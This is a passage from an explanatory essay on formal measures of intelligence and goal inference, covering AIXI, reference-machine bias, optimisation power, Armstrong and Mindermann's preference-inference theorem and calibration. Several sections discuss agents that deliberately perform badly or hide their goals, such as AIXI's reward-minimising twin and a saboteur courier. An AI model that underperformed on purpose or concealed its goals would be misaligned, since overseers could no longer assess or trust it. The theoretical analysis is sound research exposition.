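Legg and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence rises from the random agent to the table learner, then the longer-memory agent, then the two-step planner. The slide game alone would give a different order, because a random player at the bottom climbs half the time and earns about 0.23 on average over the whole game, far more than a player who always rests. The ranking therefore depends on the table learner doing better than chance in most other environments. Legg and Hutter say it clearly would, but they don't prove it.

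Deep Blue ranks below even the table learner. Describing chess takes a fairly long program, so the game has a small weight, and in other environments Deep Blue misses trivial patterns. Legg and Hutter are less sure where humans would rank. They think people should do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and they wonder whether some learning algorithms might score about as well.

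### AIXI

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It first assigns every computable environment a probability based on its weight, 2⁻ᴷ. It revises these probabilities as it observes more, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. The test uses the same weights, so no agent can do better on average. AIXI cannot run on any computer, because no program can calculate *K* in general.

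An agent with the best average can still do worse than another agent in a particular environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that nobody would want to be a passenger in a car driven by AIXI, which starts out knowing nothing about Earth. Google's self-driving system would drive better but do worse than AIXI at tasks unrelated to driving. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues including Legg and Hutter, likewise says that a specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, but that AIXI eventually wins as the set gets broader.

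AIXI also cannot consider a world that contains another AIXI, such as a prisoners' dilemma against its own twin, because it considers only computable environments and is not computable itself. Genewein and colleagues say that an extension of the theory, set out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), deals with this by letting an agent reason about environments that contain other universal agents.

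### The reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter measure lengths on a fixed *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. They consider that the choice of machine hardly affects complexity, because any such machine can imitate any other using a translation program. Switching machines therefore lengthens a description by at most the length of the translation program.

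But a fixed number of bits can change the weights greatly, because description length is in the exponent. If a new machine shortens an environment's description by 20 bits, the environment's weight rises by a factor of about a million. Hibbard (2008) argued that the measure is biased unless the machine is constrained. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how severe the bias can be.

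Their construction starts with any policy that a computer could follow, such as "do nothing". They then define an environment that behaves like the usual weighted mixture of all computable environments as long as the agent does nothing. If the agent ever does anything else, it goes to "hell", where the reward is 0 forever. On a suitably designed machine, this environment has such a short description that it outweighs all the others together. The others still have some weight, so the machine meets the formal requirements.

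Suppose an AIXI built on this machine is 99% sure that it is in the environment with the threat. Trying anything new has an expected value of at most 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. If doing nothing has an expected value of 0.05, AIXI does nothing. It also never finds out that the threat is empty, because the environment with the threat gives an agent that does nothing exactly the same observations as the usual mixture. Leike and Hutter call this a "dogmatic prior", because the fear of hell makes the agent conform to an arbitrary ideology.

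Predictors don't get stuck in this way, because they see the next symbol in a sequence whether or not they guessed it correctly. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that changing the machine therefore changes a predictor's number of mistakes only by a constant. No such guarantee is possible for AIXI, the paper notes, and AIXI, like any agent, sees only the consequences of the actions it takes.

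The choice of machine can distort the score as well as the agent:

- If the examiners use the machine designed around "do nothing", that policy gets close to the highest possible score. Any other policy that a computer could follow can get the same treatment.
- If they use an ordinary machine to test an AIXI that has a dogmatic prior, its score can be close to the lowest possible, because the prior can make it imitate a terrible policy.
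- They can also ruin the score of an ordinary AIXI. They find out which action it takes first, and give nearly all the weight to an environment in which that action leads to hell and any other leads to the highest reward forever.

Leike and Hutter also describe a machine on which every policy gets the same score if only a fixed number of rounds counts. Each program on this machine begins with a string of bits that scrambles the agent's actions. All such strings are equally likely, so the agent's choice of actions makes no difference on average.

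Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective". Hutter had also proved that no agent can do better than AIXI in one environment without doing worse in another. Leike and Hutter show that this result does not favour AIXI, because it is true of every policy. For any policy, there is an environment that rewards agents for following that policy and punishes them for deviating from it.

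### Can a better machine solve the problem?

Nobody has found a good definition of a "natural" universal machine, which an examiner would need in order to exclude these machines as contrived. Leike and Hutter discuss an attempt by Markus Müller, who tried to identify the natural machines by looking at how easily universal machines simulate one another, but the calculation turned out to have no solution.

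One could also allow only machines that can imitate an ordinary one with a short translation program. But the machine behind the dogmatic prior easily meets this requirement, needing no more than about 7 extra bits in the example above, where trying anything new is worth at most about 0.01. Requiring a short translation in the other direction as well may not help, because its length depends largely on how complicated the favoured policy is, and "do nothing" is very simple. Someone would also still have to decide which machine counts as ordinary.

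Other researchers have changed the agent instead. Tor Lattimore designed a version of AIXI that explores more and whose average performance approaches the best available in any computable environment, whatever the reference machine. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent can meet this guarantee even by walking into a trap where every option is bad, because it then does as well as any agent could in the trap. Lattimore's agent also has to try actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Changing the agent also leaves open which reference machine examiners should use for the test.

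Genewein and colleagues suggest limiting the test to tasks of "current and future human interest", or giving such tasks more weight. A strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI. They say they use the score as a formal guide to what happens as the range of tasks gets wider, rather than literally. They also accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, by the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski, rejects the weights for a more basic reason. They say that people differ enormously in what they mean by "simplicity", and that they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely, however one defines the word. Changing the reference machine changes what counts as simple, so Leike and Hutter's results show how much can depend on the definition.

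### Running an approximate test

Some machines give bad results, but an ordinary one might still give sensible ones. To find out, Legg and Veness turned the formula into a test that a computer can run, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, 2011).

Legg and Veness avoid calculating *K* by generating programs at random, one bit at a time. A program of *n* bits has probability 2⁻ⁿ of being generated, so short programs appear more often. Each program serves as an environment, and an agent's score is its average reward over thousands of them. The reference machine is based on BF, a programming language with eight symbols, to which Legg and Veness added an instruction that produces random symbols. They discard any program that takes more than 1,000 steps in a round, because there is no general way to tell whether a slow program will finish.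 They also run each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random scores zero on average.

In runs of 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked in the order Legg and Veness expected. An agent that only tracked the average reward of each action beat the random agent. Three versions of Q-learning, a standard method for learning which actions pay off in the long run, did better, and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI, scored highest. But MC-AIXI learned slowly and did not rank first in shorter runs. Its score rose consistently when it planned more. Giving it a longer memory seemed to stop helping after a certain point, but the measurements were too imprecise to be sure.

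The results stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed details of the reference machine, such as the number of symbols it could write, but they tested only variations on this one machine. They call the dependence on the reference machine "perhaps the most worrying potential problem" and say that other machines need testing.

*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) calls Legg and Hutter's score, which covers all environments, practically uncomputable and replaces it with a simpler one based on a finite list of tasks. Each task has a score between 0 and 1 and a weight for its difficulty. A computer can calculate this score, but the result depends on which tasks and weights someone chooses. Suppose one agent scores 1 on an easy task and 0.2 on a hard one, while another scores 0.6 on both. The first agent ranks higher only if the easy task has more weight.

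*On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) treats all intelligence as a way of producing new examples of a concept from given ones. Legg and Hutter's measure is then a special case, in which the concept is the behaviour that earns the most reward in an environment.

### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky's measure doesn't need rewards. It needs a ranking of the possible outcomes from best to worst according to the goal, and a way to say how large a share of the possibilities each outcome takes up. To calculate an agent's optimisation power, we find the fraction of possibilities that are at least as good as the outcome it reached, and express that fraction in bits:

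*optimisation power* = log₂(1 / *fraction at least as good*)

An outcome in the best half scores 1 bit, one in the best quarter scores 2 bits, and one in the best 1,024th scores 10 bits. Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because the fractions are often tiny. For example, it would take far more than a trillion random rearrangements of the letters in a book to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

Suppose a courier has ten parcels and wants as many as possible to arrive. Each parcel either arrives or doesn't, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. If we weight them equally, delivering all ten is worth 10 bits. If nine arrive, 11 combinations are at least as good (ten with one parcel lost and one with none lost), so the result is worth log₂(1,024/11), or about 6.5 bits.

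But there are other reasonable ways to count. We could treat each total from 0 to 10 as equally likely. Or we could ask what would have happened without the courier's efforts, if, for example, each parcel had a 90% chance of arriving anyway. The same perfect delivery gets a very different score in each case:

| How we weigh the possibilities | Chance that all ten arrive | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
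| Every combination equally likely | 1 in 1,024 | 10 bits |
| Every total from 0 to 10 equally likely | 1 in 11 | 3.5 bits |
| Each parcel has a 90% chance of arriving anyway | about 1 in 3 | 1.5 bits |

Yudkowsky describes the baseline as the probabilities "in the absence of optimization", which is closest to the last row. He adds that people often use a different baseline without noticing. A solution that seems obvious to humans doesn't strike them as improbable, even if a chimpanzee could never find it. He thinks many people said that AI had made no progress partly because they gave machines no credit for anything that came easily to humans.

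A formal model in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) also requires a baseline. It defines an optimiser as a function that takes an amount of power, a goal and a starting set of probabilities over states of the world, and returns new probabilities. With zero power, the probabilities don't change. As power increases, they become increasingly concentrated on states that are good for the goal. Power is an input to this model, while Yudkowsky calculates it from the result.

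### Luck, difficulty and effort

Suppose someone who wants a house buys a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and wins. The outcome scores about 20 bits, twice the courier's 10, although buying the ticket was a bad plan. Yudkowsky suggests that with a full utility function, instead of just a ranking, we could score the plan by counting the possible plans with at least as high an expected utility, with fewer such plans meaning a higher score. Buying a lottery ticket would then score poorly, because many other plans offer a better chance of getting a house.

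This requires knowing what each plan is likely to lead to, and Yudkowsky assumes that whoever does the measuring knows more than the agent. That extra knowledge can lead to the wrong verdict when the agent is unlucky. For example, the intelligent player's "Yes" in the thirteenth round was a terrible plan according to the probabilities of the questioner with the gun.

One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected by comparing two tasks that each require an output of 10 million bits. In the first, all the bits must be the same. Only two outputs qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization, although a few lines of code can achieve it. In the second, the bits must form an MP3 file of a nice-sounding song. Far more outputs qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, yet the task seems much harder. Yudkowsky replied that difficulty depends on who is searching. An agent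 that could only try random outputs and learn whether each one succeeded would find the first task harder. The number of bits measures how small a share of the possible outputs would succeed, not how hard the task is for a particular agent.

Another commenter imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now bring about outcomes that Einstein can't, but nobody would call him more intelligent. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as bits in a single area, so a password that helps with one kind of problem shouldn't count for much. But this brings back the question of how to weight different kinds of problem, which Legg and Hutter needed a reference machine to answer.

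The size of the goal also limits the score. An agent that wants only to stop a coin from landing heads on its next toss can score about 1 bit at most. A commenter pointed out that this limit holds even if the agent vaporises the coin and then builds a vast structure around a star to power its checks that the coin is gone.

The word "efficient" in Yudkowsky's definition matters because the number of bits doesn't depend directly on how much time or computation the agent used. In the forum discussion *how to measure optimisation power*, one participant replied that the measure already accounts for time and computation, since a program that calculates forever without doing anything achieves nothing. That is true of an agent that runs out of time, but two agents that reach the same outcome get the same score even if one uses a thousand times as much computation.

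Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate exact optimisation power for most real problems. He regards it, like expected utility, as a standard to aim at.

### Agents that want something else

A father playing chess with his young daughter may want her to win without noticing that he let her. This takes skill, because he has to find moves that are bad enough to lose but not obviously bad. A chess rating based on these games would put him among the weakest players.

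Legg and Hutter's measure has the same limitation. They say the random agent has the lowest universal intelligence only among agents "that are not actively trying to perform badly". Leike and Hutter describe AIXI's "twin sister", which makes the same calculations as AIXI but tries to get as little reward as possible. It gets the lowest possible score, well below the random agent's. Yet getting the lowest score is exactly as hard as getting the highest, because replacing every reward *r* with 1 − *r* turns one task into the other.

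Legg and Hutter avoid this problem in theory by stipulating that the agent's goal is to collect reward. In practice, the examiner has to find a reward that the agent actually wants. If a cat doesn't like the treats, it will do badly on a puzzle however clever it is. Legg and Hutter also note that an animal tested with rewards may fail either because it can't solve the task or because it hasn't learned what the task is.

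Optimisation power depends on whose ranking of outcomes we use. Suppose the courier is a saboteur who wants every parcel to go missing, and he succeeds. He scores 0 bits on his employer's ranking, because all 1,024 combinations are at least as good as this one, but 10 bits on his own, because no other combination is as good.

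## How can it be measured when the goal is not known?

If a chess player loses every game, the results alone don't show whether he is trying to win and playing terribly or trying to lose and doing it very well, like a father who lets his daughter win.

It helps to know who he played. If all his opponents were grandmasters, we learn almost nothing from the losses, because nearly everyone loses to grandmasters. If he loses every game to someone who moves at random, we should be suspicious, because two players who move at random often draw. But suppose the player is a program that rates every legal move and plays the lowest-rated one. The programmer may have left a stray minus sign in the part that defines the goal, so that the program aims to lose, or in the part that picks the move, so that it aims to win but picks its worst moves. Its moves are the same in both cases, whoever the opponent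 is.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem is general. They divide an agent into two parts. The reward function *R* gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how well it serves what the agent wants. The planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The policy *π* is the joint product of the two:

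*π* = *p*(*R*)

In the easiest case, the observer already knows the environment and the entire policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never come up. The observer only has to work out which planner and which reward function produced the policy. This is like finding the width and height of a rectangle from its area. An area of 12 fits 3 × 4, 2 × 6 and infinitely many other pairs.

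Their first theorem is that every reward function fits every policy. The proof takes one line: for any policy, there is a planner that ignores its reward function and always produces that policy. Suppose a woman orders tea every morning at a café that also serves coffee. At least three explanations fit her behaviour perfectly:

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
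| Anti-rational: picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Indifferent: orders tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like these degenerate. The rewards in the first row are just a copy of the behaviour, with a 1 for whatever the woman does, and the rewards in the second row are the same with the signs reversed.

More sensible explanations also have opposites that fit the behaviour equally well. For any planner *p*, we can define an opposite planner, −*p*, that does with each reward function what *p* would do with its negative. If *p* and a reward function *R* fit the behaviour, then so do −*p* and −*R*, because the two minus signs cancel. For example, if a man usually eats well but sometimes gives in to cake, his behaviour fits both a wish to be healthy that he sometimes fails to act on and a wish to be ill that he nearly always fails to act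 on.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer rewards from behaviour, already knew of milder ambiguities. Some are harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. Others disappear if the agent always acts optimally and the observer can watch it in enough different environments. But when the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is, more watching may not help, since the observer in the theorem already knows everything the agent would do.

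Someone who tries to help an agent without knowing its goal may do harm. A coach who whispers good moves to a losing player, for example, might be helping him, but might ruin his plan if he is trying to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann define an agent's regret, for a given reward function, as the difference between the most reward it could have received and the reward it did receive. They apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever a helper does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the maximum possible. Since every reward function fits the agent's behaviour, the helper can't use that behaviour to rule this reward function out.

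### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

It seems silly to say that the woman hates tea and reliably orders what she hates. Occam's razor is the obvious way to exclude such explanations, and Armstrong and Mindermann test it using the joint Kolmogorov complexity of a planner and a reward function.

Applying the planner to the reward function generates the policy, so no pair that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs come close to this minimum, because a few lines of code turn a policy into any of them. Suppose that describing a person's policy takes 1,000 bits, a degenerate pair takes 1,020, and a sensible account of what the person wants and where they go wrong takes 1,300. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, the degenerate pair is 2²⁸⁰ times more probable than the sensible account. Simplicity also hardly distinguishes the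 sensible account from its mirror image, which needs only two more minus signs. If these add 5 bits, the mirror image is only 32 times less probable, even though the two accounts disagree about everything the person wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that degenerate pairs are simple, given some assumptions about the programming language, but they only argue that sensible ones are more complex. One argument concerns anchoring, the tendency of irrelevant numbers to influence people's estimates. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of a shopper has to specify how much of her offer comes from liking chocolate and how much from the number, and do the same for every other bias. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and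 the same person may change their mind, so any particular verdict contains information that isn't in the policy.

This argument is convincing for humans but weaker for simple machines. The shortest description of a chess program's policy may be the program itself, which searches for moves that lead to a win. The sensible account is then about as short as the degenerate ones, but simplicity still doesn't favor it over them.

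Changing how we measure simplicity doesn't help much. Counting computing time as well as length makes little difference, because the indifferent planner takes no longer to run than the policy does. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes the three pairs in the table, but one can construct other pairs that split the complexity in any proportion. Someone could also design a programming language in which the sensible account is written as the single symbol "0", but that language would be as contrived as the reference machines that make doing nothing look intelligent.

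### What has to be assumed

The observer needs assumptions that observation alone can't provide, about what agents are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions.

Economists often assume that people choose what they prefer, which implies that a chess player who loses wanted to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this assumption an acceptable approximation in many cases, but point out that someone who fails to reach an achievable goal need not have wanted to fail. A weaker assumption is that people are "noisily rational", meaning that they are more likely to choose better actions but make random mistakes. This works for a player who occasionally slips, but not for one who makes the same mistake in every game, because such a regular mistake looks like a preference.

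We could also assume how common different goals are. Suppose that one chess player in 1,000 tries to lose, and that our player has lost 20 games in a row to an opponent who wins 90% of games against beginners who are trying to win. Such a beginner would lose all 20 with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, while someone trying to lose would almost always lose them all. The losing streak therefore makes it about 8 times as likely that our player is losing on purpose, but the probability is still less than 1%, so he is probably a beginner who is trying to win.

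This calculation leaves out the hypothesis that the player wants to win but always picks his worst moves, which predicts the 20 losses perfectly. We ignore it because we assume hardly anyone is like that. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that humans share many such assumptions, since people constantly judge each other's preferences and often agree.

An observer may learn more by looking inside the agent. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds two kings, and the five shared cards are a third king, a queen, two tens and a seven. Only the other two tens would beat her, which is unlikely, but Bob has been playing confidently. Alice decides to call, so the better hand takes the money. Calling is rational if she wants the money and judges her chances by the cards. It is equally rational if she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting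 him win, and judges by his confidence that he has the tens. The two goals are opposites, but Alice pursues either one rationally because her estimate of her chances also differs. The observer therefore has to infer her beliefs as well as her goal and her skill.

If Alice were a program, her code might show whether she was trying to win or lose. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. But this only works if a variable named something like "chance of winning" actually represents her chance of winning, and a human brain has no labelled variables. We could also watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work in practice, but only because we already make so many assumptions about other people.

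### Goals as predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that we are justified in attributing goals and beliefs to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. He called this the intentional stance. Suppose a chess program has 32 legal moves. If we know nothing about the program, we give each move a probability of 1/32. If we assume that it wants to win, we might expect one of four good moves, each with a probability of 1/4. If it then plays one of those four, we gave that move eight times the probability we would have given it without assuming a goal, a gain of 3 bits.

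But we would expect the same four moves from an agent that wants to win and plays well as from one that wants to lose but picks the worst moves for that goal, so we can't choose between these explanations by how well they predict. The intentional stance also doesn't specify exactly what behaviour to expect from an agent with a given goal, especially one that makes mistakes.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how well one can predict what a system does by assuming that it is pursuing a goal. Calculating it requires a policy, a model of the environment (or a way to run policies in it), and a utility function or a set of candidate utility functions.

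In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row of squares. Cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right, and the mouse can see which. It moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1, so the mouse's expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

To predict the behaviour of an agent with this goal, MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success the agent could have. For each level, they take the policy that is as random as possible while still achieving it, which avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond its goal and its success. They then find the policy that best predicts the real one and compare it with guessing at random:

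*goal-directedness* = average of ln(*predicted probability of the action taken*) − ln(1 / *number of options*)

For the mouse, the best prediction is that it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The average logarithm is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

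A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because the score is meant to measure how unlikely it is that the mouse's success or failure is an accident. They mention that any policy that does worse than chance could be given a negative score, but the sign would only indicate which way the mouse runs. The observer would still have to assume a utility function to say whether the mouse wants the cheese and is terrible at getting it, or hates cheese and is good at avoiding it.

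The score also doesn't measure skill, because its maximum depends on the size of the problem. With two options it can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, however clever the mouse is, while with four the limit is ln 4, or about 1.39. A larger problem gives an agent more opportunity to show that it is pursuing a goal.

When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues try many utility functions and keep the one with the highest score. They tested this in a small simulated world where an agent has to walk from one corner to another without being blown off a cliff. When they enlarged the target from one square to four, the score for the agent's actual goal fell, because more policies now did well at that goal, but the score for the best-fitting goal stayed high. The agent was heading for the nearest target squares, so it looked as though it wanted only those, and the search found that narrower goal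 instead of the one the agent was built to pursue.

The measure can also fail to distinguish means from ends. If a student's work can affect her chances of getting a job only through her exam grade, she will score at least as high for pursuing the grade as for pursuing the job. MacDermott and colleagues prove that this holds for any intermediate step that carries all of an agent's influence on its target.

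The choice of which variables to measure matters even more. Any agent that never acts at random gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, like the rational tea-drinker in the table. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving the agent's own actions out of the variables it might care about. But if they also leave out something it does care about, the score can be misleadingly low. They describe the score as a measure of the evidence that the chosen variables provide, so a low score doesn't show that an agent has no goal.

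### Comparing an agent with random policies

A measure by Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical approaches to AI alignment, is intended to identify an agent's goal and its competence together. For each possible utility function *U*, we ask what share of randomly chosen policies would do at least as well by *U* as the agent's own policy. Competence, written *g*, is the negative logarithm of that share:

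*g* = −log₂(*share of random policies that do at least as well*)

The measure *g* resembles optimisation power, except that it ranks policies instead of outcomes, so luck doesn't raise an agent's score. We then subtract *K*(*U*), the complexity of the utility function *U*. Each extra bit of *g* − *K*(*U*) doubles the probability that *U* is the agent's goal.

Suppose a robot goes through a maze with ten junctions and turns left or right at each. That makes 1,024 routes, which we treat as equally likely. Four of them lead to a charging station, and the robot takes one of the four. With made-up but plausible complexities, the results are:

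| Possible goal | Share at least as good | *g* | *K*(*U*) | *g* − *K*(*U*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the charging station | 4 in 1,024 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Nothing matters | all | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Take exactly this route | 1 in 1,024 | 10 | 13 | −3 |
| Avoid the charging station | all | 0 | 6 | −6 |

If these are the only candidates, there is about a 93% probability that the robot is trying to reach the charging station. The goal of taking exactly this route has the highest *g*, but its description is too long.

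The last row shows how the measure avoids the problem of mirror images. A robot that wanted to avoid the station but always did the opposite of what it wanted would also take this route. But the measure counts a goal only if the agent achieves it better than most random policies would. This excludes anti-rational agents by a normative assumption, which is reasonable. The same comparison applies to the chess player. If he loses every game to someone who moves at random, few random policies would lose as often, so he counts as good at losing. If he loses every game to grandmasters, nearly all random policies would do the same, so his *g* is close to zero whether his goal is to win or to lose.

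The result depends on how we choose the random policies. Suppose a maze has 1,000 junctions and the robot is following a program 100 bits long. If all routes are equally likely, the goal "do exactly what this program does" has a *g* of 1,000 and takes only slightly more than 100 bits to describe. If, for example, one route in 2³⁰⁰ reaches the charging station, this goal easily beats "reach the charging station". Under this measure, the robot's goal would then be to do exactly what its own program does.

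Kosoy's remedy is to choose simple policies more often than complex ones. A random program then matches the robot's with a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the copied goal gains about 100 bits but takes slightly more than that to describe. If one random program in 2⁶⁰ reaches the station, the goal of reaching it gains 60 bits and takes 5 to describe, so it scores 55, far more than the copied goal. A policy now earns credit only to the extent that finding a program that does as well is harder than describing the goal.

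Like Legg and Hutter's score, the measure relies on *K*, which no program can calculate in general. A more serious objection is that when goals recommend nearly the same behaviour, the measure ranks them by simplicity alone. A woman who spends her life helping others may further the goal "produce pleasant brain chemistry" as well as she furthers a richer idea of happiness. If the first goal takes 10 fewer bits to describe, the measure treats it as about 1,000 times more probable, even if she would be horrified by a world of contented brains in vats.

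Strange beliefs can also make an agent appear to have a goal it doesn't have. A robot that never moves may want to stay where it is, or it may believe, like the AIXI with a dogmatic prior, that moving leads to hell. Another version of Kosoy's measure accounts for this by also penalizing beliefs that depart from a standard prior.

### Looking for what most goals require

We might not need to identify the goal. One proposal is to call an agent intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals, which are goals that help with very many final goals. For example, an agent that wants to make as many paperclips as possible needs energy, and so does one that wants to make staples.

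The proposal responds to a weakness of any test with a fixed goal, which is that it can rate a competent agent as stupid for pursuing a different goal. Suppose a paperclip maker and a staple maker each capture 100 units of energy and turn them into 1,000 of their product, while a less competent paperclip maker captures 5 units and makes 50 paperclips. Counting paperclips would rank the less competent agent above the staple maker, whereas counting captured energy would rank the two competent agents equally and far above the third. As in Legg and Hutter's test, a single unlucky failure doesn't count against an agent.

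We can first find agents that are equally intelligent and then ask how else they differ, rather than starting with a goal and measuring how well an agent pursues it. If one agent makes paperclips and another makes staples, that looks very much like a difference in goals. This approach could help with an animal like a mouse, whose brain may not contain a utility function and may instead have learned how promising each situation is.

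Inferring a goal from such values takes care, because some values follow from others. Suppose an agent at a fork can go left or right and must then stay there forever, and it values the left at 3 and the right at 5. The fork must then have a value of 5, because that is the best it leads to. We can change the values of the end points freely, but the fork's value depends on them, so the end points are the natural place to look for the agent's goal. When the agent can go round in circles, it is much harder to tell which values are free and which follow from the others.

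Critics have pointed out that the definition doesn't suit tasks with a single turn. An agent that answers one maths question and then stops has no later turn in which to use the resources it gathers. A defender can reply that important tasks, such as inventing a technology, take many turns, but a definition of intelligence should arguably cover tasks of any length. We could grade single answers for accuracy instead, but then an agent that deliberately gives wrong answers would count as stupid, which is the same problem we had with the chess player who loses on purpose.

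Another objection is that gathering resources is a consequence of intelligence, not a definition of it. We would like to prove from a definition of intelligence that intelligent agents tend to gather resources, which would be trivial if the definition already said so. A third objection is that the measure may not suit weaker agents. A bee and a locksmith control such different things that there may be little they both need, and the resources that agents need may only converge once they are capable enough to affect most of their surroundings. The measure also works badly for unusual goals, since an agent that wanted only to shut itself down would score poorly however efficiently it did so.

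Chess contains a small example of convergence. In a problem called a selfmate, White has to force an unwilling Black to checkmate White. This usually takes strong pieces, because White must control the board to leave Black no other move. Strong pieces are therefore useful both for winning and for losing to an opponent who doesn't want to win. But against an opponent who wants to win, a player can lose without controlling anything, so counting pieces would be a poor measure of how well the player was pursuing that goal.

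### Two quantities, one set of observations

An agent's competence and its goal may be distinct even if nobody can infer them separately from its behaviour, just as a rectangle's width and height are distinct even if only its area is known. Armstrong and Mindermann assume this distinction, since a planner in their framework accepts any reward function, and so every combination of planner and reward function exists by definition. Their theorem is therefore not evidence for or against Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

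Not knowing the goal affects how someone could test the thesis on real agents. If a researcher presents a machine that pursues a bizarre goal with great skill, a sceptic could reply that it is pursuing an ordinary goal badly. To answer, the researcher has to assume something about how competent agents behave or what they are likely to want. Assuming that competent agents want sensible things would rule out the researcher's interpretation before anyone had examined the machine.

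In ordinary cases the right assumptions are often easy to defend. If the losing chess player starts to win as soon as someone offers him $1,000 a game, nearly everyone will conclude that he had been losing on purpose or not trying. His moves are also consistent with his being indifferent to money and victory, and having a planner that just happens to produce wins on days when there is a prize. That explanation is hard to believe because of everything else we know about how people come to play chess.

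## How does it differ from being good at knowing things?

Epistemic ability is skill at forming accurate beliefs and predictions. It usually goes together with practical intelligence, because it is hard to choose good actions without knowing what they will lead to. But we judge beliefs by their accuracy and actions by how likely they are to further a goal, and an agent can do well by one standard and badly by the other.

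### Three weather forecasters

Beliefs can be more or less accurate, meaning close to the truth, and more or less calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

Suppose it rains on 50 days out of 100. Ann gives rain a 50% chance every day. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. Ben gives rain a 90% chance on half of the days and a 10% chance on the other half. It rains on 45 of the 90% days and 5 of the 10% days, so he is also perfectly calibrated, and his forecasts are far more informative. Cal sorts the days as Ben does, but he is overconfident and says 100% where Ben says 90%, and 0% where Ben says 10%.

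A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, where rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0. Lower scores are better. Ben's score, for example, is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09.

Suppose a commuter rates the nuisance of carrying an umbrella at 1 and that of getting caught in the rain without one at 20. She should carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 5%. She carries it every day if she listens to Ann or Ben, but if she listens to Cal, she leaves it at home on 50 days and gets soaked on 5 of them. A second commuter also rates carrying an umbrella at 1 but rates getting caught at only 2, so he should carry one only when the chance of rain is above 50%.

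| Forecaster | Brier score | Cost to the first commuter | Cost to the second commuter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (always 50%) | 0.25 | 100 | 100 |
| Ben (90% or 10%) | 0.09 | 100 | 60 |
| Cal (100% or 0%) | 0.10 | 150 | 60 |

Ben's forecasts are much more accurate than Ann's, but the first commuter gains nothing by using his instead of Ann's. His forecasts are only slightly more accurate than Cal's, yet using them instead of Cal's saves her a third of her costs. The second commuter gains by switching from Ann to Ben, but not from Cal to Ben. The value of the forecasts depends on what the listener wants, which Brier scores don't take into account.

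### Why information usually helps

Ben's forecasts are at least as good as Ann's for both commuters because free information never lowers an agent's expected utility, as the statistician I. J. Good proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967).

Suppose a bet pays 10 if the top card of a deck is red and loses 10 if it is black, at even odds. An agent that has to choose blind expects 0 whether it accepts the bet or not. If it may look at the card first, it accepts when the card is red and declines when it is black:

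*blind* = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0

*after looking* = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

Looking is therefore worth 5. A quick glimpse that shows the right colour 80% of the time is worth 3. Half the time it shows red, and accepting is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. The other half it shows black, and the agent declines.

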